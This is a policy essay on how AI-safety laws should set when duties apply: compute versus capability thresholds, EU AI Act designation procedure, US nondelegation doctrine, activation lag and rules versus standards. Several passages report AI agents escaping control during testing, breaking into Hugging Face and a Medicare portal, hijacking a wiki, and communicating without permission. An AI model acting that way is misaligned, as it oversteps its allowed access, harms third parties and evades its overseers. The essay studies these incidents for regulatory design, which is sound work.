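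For expensive duties, the standard weakens the protection against wrong forecasts. Cheap tests stop being reassuring once models are good at answering questions, which may be long before they are dangerous. If that happens in 2026 and the danger arrives in 2042, the duty is unnecessary for 16 years, much as it would be under a compute threshold. Unlike a compute threshold, though, this standard lets a developer end the duty by showing that its model fails a harder test. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for limit evals, but also to prefer tests that models fail, so someone else has to approve the test design.

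An early-warning level, or alert threshold, is a lower score that starts preparations before the main duty applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records one case in which a model crossed a developer's alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks but remained below the higher capability level. A statute could require more frequent tests and a security plan at the alert threshold, and reserve the expensive safeguards for the higher level. A false alarm would then lead only to extra tests and a security plan, and it would be easier to justify requiring several tests and a demanding standard of proof at the higher level.

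How much this helps depends on how quickly models get from one level to the next. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026 and had a Critical one by September. Seven months is long enough to hire testers and restrict access to a model. Protecting the weights from a foreign intelligence service could take much longer. Karnofsky expects strong security to need a lot of advance planning.

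## Who decides that the line has been crossed

OpenAI itself rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and then decided which restrictions were enough. A statute can let the developer decide whether a model has crossed the line, or give that decision to an official or a court. It can also presume that every model above a numerical threshold is dangerous and let a developer argue that its own model is an exception.

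These arrangements differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Who decides | Example | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Capability thresholds in frameworks under SB 53 | No extra safeguards |
| The statute, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | The duty applies |
| An official, by designation | AI Act, Commission decision on one model | No duty |
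| A court | Negligence suit after an accident | No liability |

A court is usually the last to decide. In a negligence suit, a judge or jury decides after the harm whether the developer took reasonable care. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) consider liability well suited to uncertainty. One advantage is that nobody needs to describe the dangerous ability in advance. But liability can prevent the first disaster only if developers fear having to pay, and no developer could pay for damage in the trillions.

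### The European procedure

The AI Act uses the first three arrangements, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The developer acts first, by notifying the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the notice is due within two weeks and must include the information demonstrating that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer of a model below 10^25 FLOP must also notify the Commission if the model has such capabilities, but only the developer's own tests would reveal that it does.

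A developer that wants an exemption for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must show in the same notice that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its "specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. For example, a company whose expensive training run produced a poor model could submit the model's test scores. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, but the duties apply in the meantime, so a slow answer hurts the developer rather than the public.

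The Commission can designate models that the presumption misses. These include models that a developer should have notified and didn't, and models with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those above the line. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
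- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives no weights or passing score, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an overall assessment. For models that underlie AI agents, the Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. It could therefore designate a small distilled model that falls below the compute threshold, provided it knew the model existed.

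A scientific panel is supposed to help decide whether a model has crossed the line. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must state its facts and reasons. The Commission then informs a board of member-state representatives and "may" use its powers to investigate, so an alert doesn't oblige the Commission to decide anything.

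Parts of this procedure are in use. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so the office already treats some models that way. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designation of its own or alert. The panel of 60 experts first met only in the summer of 2026, nearly a year after the duties began. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, but no alert.

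The incidents behind that meeting tested how the Commission gets its information. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter calling for the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what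 developers declare.

The Commission has more practice with designation under the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the law's threshold. The Commission still had to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation under the same law and lost in the EU's General Court more than two years later, in 2025. Because Zalando could not separate the customers who had seen other sellers' products from those who hadn't, the court let the Commission count all 83 million. A developer that keeps poor records of its training compute should expect similar treatment.

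### Contingent legislation in American law

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. But Congress may write a rule whose operation depends on whether the executive finds a particular fact. Lawyers call this contingent legislation, and a federal capability trigger that depends on an official finding would be an example.

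In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let in sugar, coffee and some other goods free of duty. The president had to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he found unreasonable. The Court reasoned that Congress had already set the rates that would then apply, and the president only determined whether the condition existed. *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) allowed more judgment. The president could change a tariff by up to half to offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad, which nobody could calculate mechanically. The Court upheld this law too, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow.

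The nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give the executive. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the president ban the interstate shipment of oil produced beyond state quotas, because Congress had not said when he should do so or required him to find anything first. The Court has not used the doctrine to strike down a federal statute since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented in that case and wants a stricter doctrine, accepted in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) that Congress may make the application of a rule depend on executive fact-finding.

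Two newer lines of cases matter more for AI. Under the major-questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means, though they still largely defer to agencies on facts.

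A clause keyed to 10^26 FLOP does well under all of these cases because Congress chooses the number and no official has to make a finding before the duty begins. Disputes over the clause's meaning would remain, such as whether the computation in a failed run counts, and judges would settle them without deferring to the agency.

A clause keyed to "dangerous capability" would probably survive a nondelegation challenge, because the Supreme Court has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest". It is more vulnerable to the other two doctrines. A judge could read "dangerous" more narrowly than the agency did, perhaps years after the agency made its finding. A developer that had to halt a training run would argue that Congress never clearly authorised such a drastic measure.

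Careful drafting removes most of this disadvantage. The statute can name the consequence, such as a halt to training, and define the capability as something testers can observe, such as a novice's chance of completing a weapon with the model's help. It can also expressly authorise the agency to define the remaining terms, which *Loper Bright* permits within limits. The agency's conclusion that a model crosses the line is then mostly a finding of fact. Weil and colleagues also recommend a purpose clause, which might let officials extend a law only to the most advanced models in a domain or to models that substantially increase a stated risk.

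Letting private evaluators make the decision raises a separate problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding terms for others. In *Consumers' Research*, it accepted a private body's role because the government agency kept the final decision. Congress could therefore base a trigger on METR's measurements, but an official should adopt the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed private organisations would assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. In the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a policy judgment more than a fact. If such an assessment bound a developer without an official's approval, the developer would have a good argument against it in court.

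These limits on delegation apply to Congress, while state constitutions set the limits for state legislatures. SB 53 largely avoids the issue by letting developers set their own capability thresholds.

### Reasons to test weakly or decide late

A developer that tests its model thoroughly may discover a reason to delay the release. Let *D* be the cost of the duty, *F* the fine for evading it, and *q* the chance that a regulator finds out about a dangerous ability that the developer's weak tests missed. If discovery brings both the duty and the fine, weak testing pays when

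*q*(*D* + *F*) < *D*, which is the same as *q* < *D*/(*D* + *F*).

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% is €1.2 billion. If the duty would cost the company €2 billion, and it would still have to comply after being caught, weak testing saves it money on average unless the chance of discovery is above 62.5%. A maximum fine of 10% would lower that threshold to about 33%. The calculation leaves out scandal and the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn, but few regulators could promise even a one-in-three chance of finding an ability that the developer had avoided looking for.

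Independent evaluators make discovery more likely if they don't depend on the developer's goodwill. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The bill is stricter with the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers. Such an organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives these organisations a strong reason to report problems, including trivial ones that might later serve as a defence. Alternatively, an agency could assign the evaluators and charge the developer for their work.

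Placing the burden of proof on the developer works even when tests are poor at detecting dangerous abilities. If a duty applies until the developer shows that its model lacks the dangerous ability, a weak test does not release the developer from that duty. A developer can still avoid a compute presumption under an American law by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so a presumption needs a power like the European Commission's to designate models below the threshold.

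Officials have incentives of their own. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles once the agency's head finds that it endangers public health or welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Act, and that the agency could decline to make a finding only for reasons based in the statute. The agency made the finding in December 2009, after a new president took office, and revoked it in February 2026 under another. Shortly before an election, an AI agency might likewise delay a finding that would halt a leading company's product.

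A deadline for a decision helps if the statute specifies what happens when the deadline passes without one. For example, if a model were automatically designated unless the Commission rejected the scientific panel's alert within 60 days and published its reasons, delay would no longer protect the developer. Under current law, when the Commission doesn't respond, the duty stays in place after a developer's rebuttal, but a model stays undesignated after an alert.

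An official may also rush a finding that would be popular, for instance after a frightening accident or against a foreign company. The US government already claims that the EU unfairly targets American firms, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The usual protections are published evidence and court review. Advice from outside experts also helps, but the EU's panel members serve renewable two-year terms, and those who want a second term may hesitate to embarrass the Commission.

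### Switching a duty off

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays below the user threshold for a year. A model's training compute never falls, so the AI Act needs another way to end a designation. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and can ask again six months after a refusal. Article 52 has no similar procedure for a model that the 10^25 presumption covers. If that model later looks harmless, the Commission can raise the threshold, but this would also release every other model below the new threshold.

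Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could also remove models from coverage as a class by raising the thresholds. The official would have to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, and publish the basis for each decision on whether to raise them. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the official published its final version.

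Weil and colleagues suggest exemptions for individual models, for example when a model has fallen out of use or has not materially contributed to a specific risk after months of deployment. The law would have to specify whether the developer, a third party or a regulator confirms this, and whether the exemption is temporary.

Months without harm are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. To be 95% confident that a model's yearly chance of causing one is below 1 in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Even with the 165 models above 10^25 FLOP in the earlier projection for the end of 2028, that would take about 18 years. The safeguards may also be why no catastrophe has happened, in which case removing them would raise the risk.

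A regulator learns more by testing the model with its safeguards off, or by checking whether equally capable models have been freely available for years without serious misuse. The developer should have to supply this evidence because it benefits from the exemption. If the exemption is temporary, the regulator can restore the duty if the evidence turns out to be wrong, unless the developer has published the model's weights by then.

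## The lag between a capability and the duty keyed to it

In the earlier hypothetical clause, testing the model and publishing a finding took the first six of the nine months before the duty took effect, and the statute accounted for only the last three. A legislature that wants a shorter activation lag has to know which step is slow.

### Where the time goes

A model has a capability as soon as training produces it, even if no one has noticed. Someone then has to elicit it by prompting the model and giving it tools until it demonstrates the capability. The result must reach the regulator, who checks it and, under some laws, designates the model. Any grace period then has to pass before the developer must comply, and the developer may comply late.

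METR describes how it elicits a model's capabilities to measure its time horizon. Its staff set up access to the model and try it on a small group of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They then run it six times on every task in the main suite, about 1,000 runs in all. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, instead of the theoretical one day, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review any run in which the model may have cheated.

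A compute threshold avoids most of this delay, and under the AI Act the duties don't even wait for the developer's two-week notice.

A company can also use a model for months before outsiders know that it exists. An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop, only a small number of OpenAI staff used it, and the company did not intend it for the public. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, so a duty keyed to METR's chart would never have applied to this one, and neither would a duty that starts at release. To cover such models, a law has to impose the duty during training or when the developer first runs the model internally.

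### Delays with dates

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May, 38 to 68 days later, depending on the day in March. Testing need take only a week or two of such a gap. METR's limited staff and its rule of publishing nothing until a model is public can explain some of the rest. In August, METR still listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, without a published time horizon.

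The attack on Hugging Face shows how long it can take to find out whose model did something. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first commands its agents ran on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July, while Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, has the attack starting on 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

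OpenAI took nine days to connect the intrusion to its agents, which is fairly quick, but the agents had been getting around its controls for much longer. One of them reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection. A team at the company noticed this kind of activity in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance, so they repaired the damaged system and restarted the tests. Some staff had already seen the capability by then, but the delay occurred because their observation did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests during those weeks.

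The longest delay was in Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. Counting from 18 June to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days.

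OpenAI said it spent the weeks between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an address for public tips, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

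| Case | Period | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March to 8 May | 38 to 68 | Testing and publishing a measurement |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 16 July | 5 | The victim detecting and disclosing the attack |
| Hugging Face | 16 to 20 July | 4 | Linking it to OpenAI's agents |
| Medicare | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | The developer finding the breach |
| Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | The developer reporting it |
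| Medicare | 10 to 15 September | 5 | The agency confirming it |

These periods cover only the early stages of activation lag, and none includes a designation or a grace period. The periods for the two attacks understate even the early stages, because they start when the agents used an ability, which the agents may already have had for some time. Both attacks are also cases that came to light, and an undiscovered incident would have no end date to record. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had hijacked a wiki, and confirmed the incident only after Reuters published a story about it.

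Outside testers can report problems faster. On 25 July the UK's AI Security Institute began a routine cyber evaluation in which models from OpenAI and another company sometimes went beyond the scope of the test. The institute told OpenAI about this on 3 August, nine days after the evaluation began. Its job was easier than OpenAI's in the Medicare case, because it was running one evaluation on simulated networks while OpenAI was searching through months of old records.

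### What a model gains during the wait

Whether a lag of some months matters depends on how much AI improves in that time. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months multiplies it by

2^(*L*/*d*).

With a doubling time of four months, a six-month lag multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

METR's estimates of *d* differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps a faster pace since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts that possible faster pace at a doubling every four months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. That March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and suggests that progress was somewhat slower than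 it had estimated in January.

| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months (an invented slowdown) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

Suppose a law requires new safeguards once a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, about two working days, and the duty takes effect a year later. With a four-month doubling time, the best models would by then have a horizon of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. With a seven-month doubling time it would be 52 hours, and with a 24-month one only 23. The safeguards the drafters had in mind would probably still suit models with a 23-hour horizon, but for models with a 128-hour horizon they might be badly out of date when the duty took effect.

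A trigger therefore works least well if forecasts of short AI timelines are right. If harm rises in proportion to how far models have moved past the trigger, a six-month lag does more than twice as much harm with a four-month doubling time as with a seven-month one, and nearly ten times as much as with a 24-month one. Most of the procedures that make a trigger fair to developers take months. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can accept a year of testing, findings and grace periods, but someone who expects it in 2028 can't.

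The estimates are also least certain for the newest models, because METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. An acceleration beyond that point would be hard to see in METR's chart, so officials could not easily tell from it that their lag had become more dangerous.

Growth in time horizon is an imperfect measure of growth in danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, though it found similar exponential trends, at very different levels, in other fields. If the trigger is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon, a model twice as capable may add little danger, and the harm from a delay depends mainly on how many people have access to the model during it. The arithmetic fits hacking and the automation of AI research better, because an agent that can complete longer tasks can do more damage in those areas.

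### Starting the clock earlier

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold below the danger level by as much as models will improve during the lag. If a time horizon of 16 hours is dangerous and the lag is 12 months, the threshold should be two hours if time horizons double every four months. It can be almost five hours if they double every seven months.

This brings a forecast back into the law, in the form of an assumed speed. Suppose the drafters assume that horizons double every *a* months, and they actually double every *d* months. The duty then comes late by

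*L*(1 − *d*/*a*) months,

and a negative result means that it comes early. If the drafters assume seven months and the truth is four, a 12-month lag makes the duty about five months late. If they assume four and the truth is seven, it comes nine months early.

OpenAI's o3 fell just short of a two-hour time horizon on METR's original tasks, and GPT-5 passed two hours in August 2025. A duty with a two-hour threshold and a 12-month lag would have started in August 2026. But METR's March 2026 evaluation put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If 16 hours were the danger level, the duty would have started about five months too late, even with a threshold at an eighth of that level. The figures come from different versions of METR's test suite, so the comparison isn't exact.

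Drafters could be cautious and use the fastest estimate, an 89-day doubling time, but this would put the threshold for a danger at 16 hours just under one hour. By 2026, the duty would have applied to many ordinary models. For expensive duties, shortening the lag is better than continuing to lower the threshold.

Regular tests during training shorten the early delay. If a developer tests every six months and a capability appears at a random time in between, it goes unnoticed for three months on average and six at most. Monthly tests, which the Center for AI Policy's draft required for medium-concern systems, cut the average to two weeks, though METR's procedure would add a week or two to each round. A law could also set the interval in training compute, so a company that trained faster would have to test more often.

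OpenAI's investigation after the Hugging Face attack gives some support for testing during training. Its researchers reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings and to communicate without permission had become more frequent as the run went on. Tests during the run might have shown this before the model was finished. But the researchers had improved their monitoring tools after learning what to look for, and the tools available in May 2026 might have missed the change.

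### Duties already in force

A reporting duty shortens the lag only if it applies before the incident. In the Medicare case, a rule that gave OpenAI 72 hours to report a breach after finding it would have cut the 29 days to three, and the Australian government would have heard after about 57 days. The other 54 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened them. It may even lengthen that period, because a company whose deadline starts with discovery has less reason to look for breaches. A duty to monitor agents while they run, or to review the records within a fixed time, would address that part of the delay.

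Reporting duties also depend on how a law defines an incident. Gomez and colleagues read the AI Act and SB 53 as mostly requiring reports only after harm has occurred. OpenAI says that its agent in the Medicare portal reached no patient records, so such a law might not have required a report. OpenAI also said that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

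A reporting duty also depends on someone reading the report and passing it on. Australia lost a day and a half because OpenAI had emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day, and more than a week passed before senior officials knew. A law can name an office that answers at all hours and require it to pass on serious reports within a day. A similar rule inside a developer could have got the late-May warnings to the people who restarted the tests in July.

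Australia is now considering such rules. On 10 November 2026, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The recommendations call for officials to consider reporting deadlines for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents involving AI agents, but they create no duty and set no start date. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Even if it took effect on 1 January, more than six months would have passed since the breach.

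Ordinary criminal law has no such delay. Australian law already banned unauthorised access to computers when the agent broke into the portal, and a government task force is examining whether anyone committed an offence. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing laws like these. Such laws already apply to whatever AI does next, but prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone at a company intended what its agent did.

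Restrictions can also begin on suspicion of a capability, as when OpenAI limited work on GPT-6 Astra before it had a firm finding. This shortens the lag by removing the wait for confirmation, but it causes more false triggers.

### The time before a capability spreads

Some lag does no harm if only a few companies have the dangerous capability while everyone else prepares. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its appearance in models that almost anyone can get. During this period, governments know what terrorists and criminals will soon be able to do with AI. They can use the time to get power companies and hospitals to improve their cyber defences, have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, and stockpile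 protective equipment.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. Frontier models need more computation each year, so officials can keep track of the few companies able to train them. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, keeps getting cheaper. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A duty on the leading developers can therefore delay the misuse of a fixed capability but not prevent it permanently.

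The size of the buffer depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In April 2025 Toner put the lag at "months or years". Kapoor and Narayanan more recently estimated it at a few months at most, and OpenAI warned in August 2026 that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the hacking abilities behind the Hugging Face attack. If the gap is three months, the half-year trigger in the earlier worked example would take effect three months after the ability became public. If news of an ability took as long to reach a government as news of the Medicare breach did, about a week of the buffer would remain.

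Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back open releases of models with new dangerous abilities, and evaluators can get better at forecasting those abilities, since a clear forecast lets preparation start before the ability arrives. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which Toner took to mean that the buffer for that danger had already begun. If such a warning comes nine months before the ability, and open models gain the ability three months after it first appears, society has a year to prepare. A statute can use that year by requiring DNA screening once a model reaches an early-warning level on a test.

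Whether a year is enough depends on the work. A DNA supplier might add a screening step in weeks, but replacing old software across a country's hospitals could take many years. Toner writes that she would not like society's chances with this approach if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

She is also less confident that adaptation would help against AI that escapes human control. Such a model could do its damage before anyone else had a copy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own computers, and most of them came from a model the public had never used.

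## Whether firms can plan for a trigger

A shorter activation lag protects the public sooner but gives developers less time to prepare. If a safeguard takes nine months to build, a company can't have it ready for a duty that starts 90 days after a finding unless it began work about six months before the finding. European Union legislators recently chose a fixed date over a trigger for one set of duties, partly because companies needed to know when the rules would start.

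### The EU's postponed high-risk rules

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. Some of these systems stand alone, such as software used in hiring, education and migration, and others are part of products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Duties such as managing risks and keeping records were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products.

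Suppliers use technical standards to learn what a duty such as record-keeping means in practice, but the standards were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reported that the committee writing them might not finish the full set before December 2026, four months after the first duties began.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, proposed a readiness trigger. The duties would begin six months after a Commission decision for stand-alone systems and 12 months after it for products. If the Commission never made that decision, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

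The decision had to confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available (quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2025). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that publishing the standards would not have started the duties without this decision. The proposal said that the measures "may include" standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines, but it did not say which of these would be enough. A supplier could have followed every meeting of the standards committee without knowing when the Commission would act. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this "a moving target" for businesses.

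The Commission did not formally compare its trigger with a new fixed date. It prepared no impact assessment because, it said, the proposal contained no policy options that could be meaningfully tested and compared. Parliament adopted a position with fixed dates on 26 March 2026, four months after the proposal. The aim was to remove uncertainty about when the rules would take effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. On 7 May, negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to turn the Commission's two long-stop dates into the start dates. The Council's statement that day said the deal "ensures legal certainty". Parliament approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

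In exchange for this certainty, the stand-alone duties start later than they could have under the Commission's version. If that version had become law on the same day in July 2026 and the Commission had issued its decision at once, the duties would have started in late January 2027, ten months before the fixed date. If the Commission had waited for the full set of standards and received them at the end of December 2026, the duties would have started about five months before the fixed date.

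The EU's data protection authorities objected to the delay itself. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that some of the reasons for it might be at least partly objective, but worried about people's fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original timeline for some duties, such as transparency. This was sensible, because a supplier can explain a good deal about its system without a technical standard. The legislators nevertheless postponed the suppliers' high-risk duties together. But they gave existing systems only until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rules on labelling AI-generated content, two months less than the Commission had proposed. Reuters (2026) reported that critics saw the deal as a surrender to large technology companies.

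Under the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the duties no longer depend on guidance being ready, and the Commission has deadlines for producing it. Guidelines for AI in products are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for such AI start. Guidance on monitoring systems after their sale is due by 2 September 2027, which gives suppliers of stand-alone systems only three months to use it before their duties start. The duties will begin even if the Commission is late, unless legislators postpone them again.

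The case is weak evidence about capability triggers, because the Commission's trigger depended on whether suppliers had the means to comply. The danger already existed, since companies were using AI to screen job applicants. The legislators also knew that the duties for stand-alone systems would start by the end of 2027, so fixing the date delayed protection by at most ten months. A fixed date for a capability that may arrive in 2028 or 2050 could be wrong by decades.

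### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, gave the standard economic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or official settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. (Standards in this legal sense are different from the technical standards that European suppliers were waiting for.)

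A rule takes more effort to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the right number in advance, but it takes less effort to apply. Under a standard, every driver has to guess what speed a court will consider excessive, and the court has to decide. Rules are therefore worth the effort when many people do similar things often, and standards suit rare and varied situations.

By this reasoning, a fixed date was the better choice for high-risk AI. The rules affect suppliers in many industries, and under a vague trigger each would have had to pay someone to predict what the Commission would consider "adequate". Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and officials can explain their intentions to each one, so companies waste less money on legal advice when a vague trigger applies only to that group.

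Kaplow's distinction is about the content of the law, but a developer can also be unsure of the facts. If a law sets the threshold at a 10% success rate in a specified trial with novices, a judge has little to interpret, but the developer still can't know the result until someone runs the trial. If the threshold is "dangerous capability", the developer can't predict the result or whether a court would decide that it meets the threshold.

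### One training run under four clauses

Suppose on 1 January 2027 a developer is planning a model for release a year later. Pre-training will use 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and end in July. Reinforcement learning will run from August to October, and testing will take place in November. A new law requires the developer to protect the model's weights against skilled thieves, which takes nine months to arrange. The table shows four ways the law could set when that duty begins.

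| The duty starts | What the developer knows a year ahead | What it doesn't know | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 1 January 2028 | The exact day | Whether legislators will move it | 12 months |
| When training passes 10^26 FLOP | Its own training plan | Whether the plan will change | About 9 months |
| 90 days after a finding that the model gives novices more than a 10% chance of making a weapon | When the tests will take place | The result | 90 days |
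| 6 months after officials confirm that security standards exist, or on 1 January 2029 if that is earlier | That the duty will start between July 2027 and January 2029 | When officials will act | 6 months |

With the fixed date, the developer has to start work by 1 April 2027.

Under the compute threshold, the duty applies if reinforcement learning makes up more than 28% of the developer's total training compute, because the total then passes 10^26 FLOP. A developer that plans a share of 35% and trains at a steady rate will cross the threshold in early October, so it must start security work almost immediately. It could instead keep the share below 28% and avoid the duty. A developer can predict whether it will cross a compute threshold because it controls how much compute it uses, which also lets it plan to stay below the threshold.

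Developers get the least notice under the capability threshold. If the testers publish their finding on 1 December 2027, the duty starts on 29 February 2028. A developer that waited for the finding would not be ready until September and would have to withdraw the model for six months.

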